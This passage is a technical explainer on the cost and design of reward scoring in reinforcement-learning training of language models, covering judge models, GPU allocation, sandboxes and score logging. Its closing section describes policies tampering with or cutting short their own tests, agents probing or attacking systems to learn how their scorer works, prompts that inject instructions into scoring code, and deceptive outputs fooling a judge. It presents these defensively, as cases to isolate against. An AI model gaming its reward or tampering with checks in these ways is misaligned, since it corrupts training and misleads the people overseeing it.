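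In the coding run, about 5% of prompts reached the limit of 30 seconds per test case. After the team sped up the rollouts, waiting for slow programs raised scoring to almost 22% of training time. The team then adapted the limit to each test case, setting it at 1.5 times the runtime of the slowest correct program so far, but never below 2 seconds or above 30. If that program took 4 seconds, the limit is 6. This saves time but adds false rejections, because a correct program that needs 7 seconds now gets a reward of 0. The same program might pass later, since the limit rises whenever a slower correct program passes.

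For software-engineering agents, the training system must prepare sandboxes before there is anything to score. Gao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found in *RollArt* that this preparation took 15% of an ordinary training step. Steps in which a sandbox failed lasted 513 seconds on average instead of 366, and in production such failures occurred about once every ten steps.

### A budget for one step

Suppose a training step has 512 prompts with 8 rollouts each, or 4,096 outputs. A judge model that generates 1,000 tokens about each output adds about 4.1 million tokens to the step. If it scores ten rubric criteria in separate calls of the same length, it generates 41 million tokens. That is five times the 8.2 million tokens generated by a policy whose rollouts average 2,000 tokens.

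One call can cover a whole rubric, as in Gunjal and colleagues' best setup, and developers can also ask for shorter assessments. But shorter reasoning led to more reward hacking in Liu, Yu and colleagues' tests, so this saving may lower the reward's quality.

Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, timed real training steps with 512 outputs each. Their reward averages a rubric score, a judge's overall score and the results of programmatic checks. They compared it with a reward that needs no model:

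| Reward | Seconds per step | Extra time |
|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 313 | |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B as judge, scoring after all rollouts finish | 563 | 80% |
| Same judge, scoring during the rollouts | 449 | 44% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B as judge, scoring during the rollouts | 337 | 8% |

The last row shows judge models adding almost no time, but it measures clock time, and the judge had its own GPUs. Weng and colleagues normally train on 16 GPUs and give the judge another 16. If one run had all 32 to itself, a step with the faster judge would use about 3.0 GPU-hours, compared with 1.4 for rules only. The faster judge is also less accurate. On RewardBench 2, the full reward scored 78.1% with it and 85.1% with the slower one.

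In the second row, scoring alone took 247 seconds. At the same rate, the 4,096 outputs in the example above would take 33 minutes.

### Sharing GPUs or keeping them apart

A frozen reward model needs GPU memory only for its weights and the text it is processing. With 7 billion parameters stored in two bytes each, the weights take 14 gigabytes. Training a policy of the same size also takes memory for gradients and the optimizer's running averages. These add at least 12 bytes per parameter, or 84 gigabytes, in the setup described in *HybridFlow* (2024), the paper behind verl.

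Models can share GPUs and take turns, or each model can have its own GPUs. Sharing lets each model use the whole cluster while it runs, but software may have to move weights in and out of memory between turns. With separate GPUs, models can run at the same time, but some GPUs are idle while others finish.

*HybridFlow* compared these arrangements for PPO with policy, reference, reward and value models of equal size. Sharing gave the highest throughput on 16 to 64 GPUs. On larger clusters, separation began to give higher throughput because the same batch left too little work for each GPU. For 13-billion-parameter models on 128 GPUs, the best arrangement gave the policy 64 GPUs, the value model 32, and the reward and reference models 16 each. When the reward and value models had 70 billion parameters, the best arrangement on 128 GPUs placed the policy, reference and reward models together on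 64 GPUs and the value model on the other 64.

Those experiments forced all responses to the same length and used scalar reward models, which made the workload predictable. A judge model's workload changes as the policy learns to write longer answers and the judge writes longer assessments. *WeChat-YATT* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a Tencent training library that adjusts the division of GPUs between policy and judge during the run. The paper reports that generation time falls and then rises as one model gets more GPUs, so a ternary search can find the best division. With 24 GPUs, the software could try giving the policy 8 and then 16. If 16 is faster, the best number must be above 8, and the search continues in that range. The library repeats the search at intervals.

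Wu and colleagues report lower generation times with this method than with a fixed division in proportion to model size, at every output length they tried. Their larger speedups come from sharing all the GPUs, in a comparison with verl, which at the time could only call a judge model on separate ones:

| Policy | Judge | GPUs | Training time compared with verl |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 1.5 billion | 16 | 59.2% lower |
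| 1.5 billion parameters | 72 billion | 32 | 20.0% lower |

With the 72-billion-parameter judge, the gain came from the stages other than scoring. Scoring became slightly slower, even though the judge had 32 GPUs instead of 24, because loading such a large model took more time than the extra GPUs saved.

Some training methods, such as DAPO, discard groups in which every rollout got the same reward and sample new ones. This makes sharing hardware less attractive, because each extra round of sampling requires another switch between policy and judge. When Wu and colleagues imposed rejection rates of 10 to 40%, keeping both models loaded side by side cut rollout time by 16 to 24%.

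### Scoring while the policy writes

Most reward functions score each rollout separately, so scoring can start while the policy is still generating other rollouts. The policy still trains on the same rollouts and scores. A judge that compares rollouts within a group can't start until the whole group is finished.

*RollPacker* combined scoring each output as it finished with the adaptive time limits and a new way of running the judge. Together, these changes shortened training steps by about 35% for a 7-billion-parameter policy with outputs of up to 8,000 tokens. The reduction was smaller, at 11%, for a 32-billion-parameter policy with outputs up to four times as long, because generating the rollouts took up more of the time.

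Scoring outputs as they arrive leaves a judge's dedicated GPUs mostly idle, because only a few arrive at a time and none arrive while the policy's weights are being updated. *StageBreaker* (2026) describes this problem in training video-generation models. In *RollArt*, four GPUs reserved for a 7-billion-parameter reward model were busy only 7.4% of the time. *RollArt* moved scoring to a serverless platform, which starts copies of a function on demand and releases the hardware afterwards. Utilization of the reward GPUs rose from 6% to 88%, and rollout time halved. This works because a frozen reward model keeps no state between outputs. A judge trained alongside the policy would also need its new weights after every update.

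Some systems go further and update the policy while an older copy is still generating rollouts, so some of the training data comes from an out-of-date policy. ROLL Flash, the system in *Part II* (2025), limits how many versions old the policy that started a rollout may be. With a limit of two, version 100 could train on rollouts begun by version 98 but not on those begun by version 97. Slow scoring counts against this limit because the policy can be updated while rollouts wait for their rewards.

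### DeepSeek-V4's sandboxes and teachers

*DeepSeek-V4* describes a sandbox platform, DSec, which runs hundreds of thousands of sandboxes at once on a single cluster. Developers choose among four kinds by changing one parameter:

- Function calls go to containers that are already running, which suits short checks that leave nothing behind.
- Ordinary containers hold a complete software environment.
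- Small virtual machines add stronger isolation, because each has its own operating-system kernel.
- Full virtual machines can run any operating system.

DeepSeek's scheduler can interrupt any training job to free GPUs for a more urgent one. The DSec platform keeps the interrupted job's sandboxes and a log of every command and its result. When the job resumes, DSec returns the logged results of finished commands instead of running them again. Repeating a command could do harm if it had already deleted a file or submitted a form. Engineers can also use the log to replay an old session exactly, but they still have to rerun a test to find out whether it is flaky, because a replay only returns the recorded result.

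DeepSeek also saves every token of an unfinished rollout, so the policy can continue from there. Starting again would favour short outputs. Suppose a policy writes answers of 1,000 and 10,000 tokens equally often, with a 10% risk of interruption for every 1,000 tokens. A short answer finishes 90% of the time and a long one only 35%. If the software discards interrupted answers and samples new ones, 72% of the finished answers will be short. No reward function can correct this, because it never receives the missing answers. The same bias can arise if a trainer discards every output whose scoring timed out.

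On-policy distillation needs teacher models instead of sandboxes. DeepSeek keeps the teachers' weights in central storage until it needs them. It stores the teachers' hidden representations and recomputes token probabilities from them, which requires each teacher's output layer. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, 7,000 numbers per representation and two bytes per number, that layer takes 1.4 gigabytes. DeepSeek therefore sorts the training examples by teacher, so that it loads each output layer once per small batch and never holds more than one in GPU memory. It says that recomputing the probabilities adds negligible overhead, but gives no timings.

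### Reproducing and explaining a score

Verma logs the version of the reward code with each output. To explain why an output scored 0, an engineer also needs the tests, the time limit and, if a judge model is used, its weights, prompt, rubric and sampling settings. Weng and colleagues generate all rubrics before training, using a dated version of GPT-5 because a provider can change the model behind an undated name. They also tried an open-weight model, which anyone can keep unchanged, but it took six hours on 16 GPUs to process 1,865 prompts. GPT-5 took ten minutes through OpenAI's API.

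Fixed versions don't make a judge's scores repeatable. Weng and colleagues took 16 fixed responses to each of 100 prompts and scored every group ten times. Without programmatic checks, a response's advantage changed sign between runs 18.6% of the time, so training would have encouraged it in one run and discouraged it in another. Adding the checks reduced this to 11.8%. To explain a past update, engineers therefore need the judge's original text and score. An invented log entry for one output might look like this:

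```json
{
  "rollout": "step-412/prompt-87/output-3",
  "policy_version": 412,
  "answer_check": {"score": 1, "status": "scored", "code": "v2.3"},
  "word_limit": {"score": 0, "status": "scored", "code": "v1.1"},
  "judge": {"score": null, "status": "timed out", "weights": "2026-08-14",
            "prompt": "v7", "seconds": 60}
}
```

A missing judge score is different from a score of 0. In Weng and colleagues' system, a check that crashes or times out runs again, and if it keeps failing, the output is counted as breaking the constraint. This keeps training going, but it makes failures caused by an overloaded server look like the policy ignoring instructions. A program that times out because of an endless loop should still score 0, so the log should distinguish timeouts caused by the policy's code from those caused by the scoring system.

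Some changes can be seen in the separate scores but not in the total. Weng and colleagues gradually reduce the weight of the judge's overall score during training. Suppose an output gets 0.6 for the rubric, 0.9 for the checks and 0.3 from the judge. With equal weights, the reward is 0.6. If the judge's weight fell to zero, the reward would rise to 0.75 even though the outputs were no better.

Engineers can't tell from training records whether accepted outputs are correct, so they should also set some aside for audits. If 1% of accepted outputs are wrong, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one wrong output. Engineers need new samples throughout the run because the policy may learn an exploit late in training.

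Verma's advice to log groups in which every rollout passed or failed works well for programmatic checks. Judge scores are rarely equal, so a warning should depend on how far apart they are. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so rewards of 0.45, 0.50 and 0.55 produce the same advantages as 0, 0.5 and 1, although the small differences may be only noise. Weng and colleagues instead subtract the mean and multiply by 6, which gives advantages of up to 0.3 for the first group and 3 for the second. In a test run, the reward rose faster with this method and reached a higher peak.

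### Keeping the policy away from the scorer

Recorded scores are useful only if the policy can't alter them. When a policy's code runs in the same sandbox as its tests, it may be able to change the tests or end them early, as in the cases Helff and colleagues list. A safer arrangement copies the finished patch into a new sandbox and adds the tests there. The program that computes the reward runs outside both sandboxes and compares the results with the expected ones itself.

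The reference answers, hidden tests and scoring logs also need to stay where the policy can't read them. An agent may search for information about its scorer if it can. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that the agents that attacked Hugging Face during an OpenAI evaluation seemed to be motivated mainly by understanding how the scorer worked.

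Running the scorer on other machines, as in *RollArt*'s serverless design, makes it easier to isolate from the policy's sandbox. *HybridFlow* also calls sandboxes and answer checks as remote functions. But a remote scorer isn't isolated if the policy's sandbox can send it requests or contains its password.

Prompts can also be a risk when a model turns them into scoring code, because an instruction hidden in a prompt may become part of the scorer. This is less likely in the method used by Weng and colleagues, where a model extracts only certain types of constraints, such as word counts and required phrases, and the checks are written from that list in a second step.

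A judge model can't be fully separated from the policy because it has to read what the policy wrote. A deceptive output can therefore win an undeserved score, but developers can keep it from making the judge run a command by denying the judge tools and access to files.
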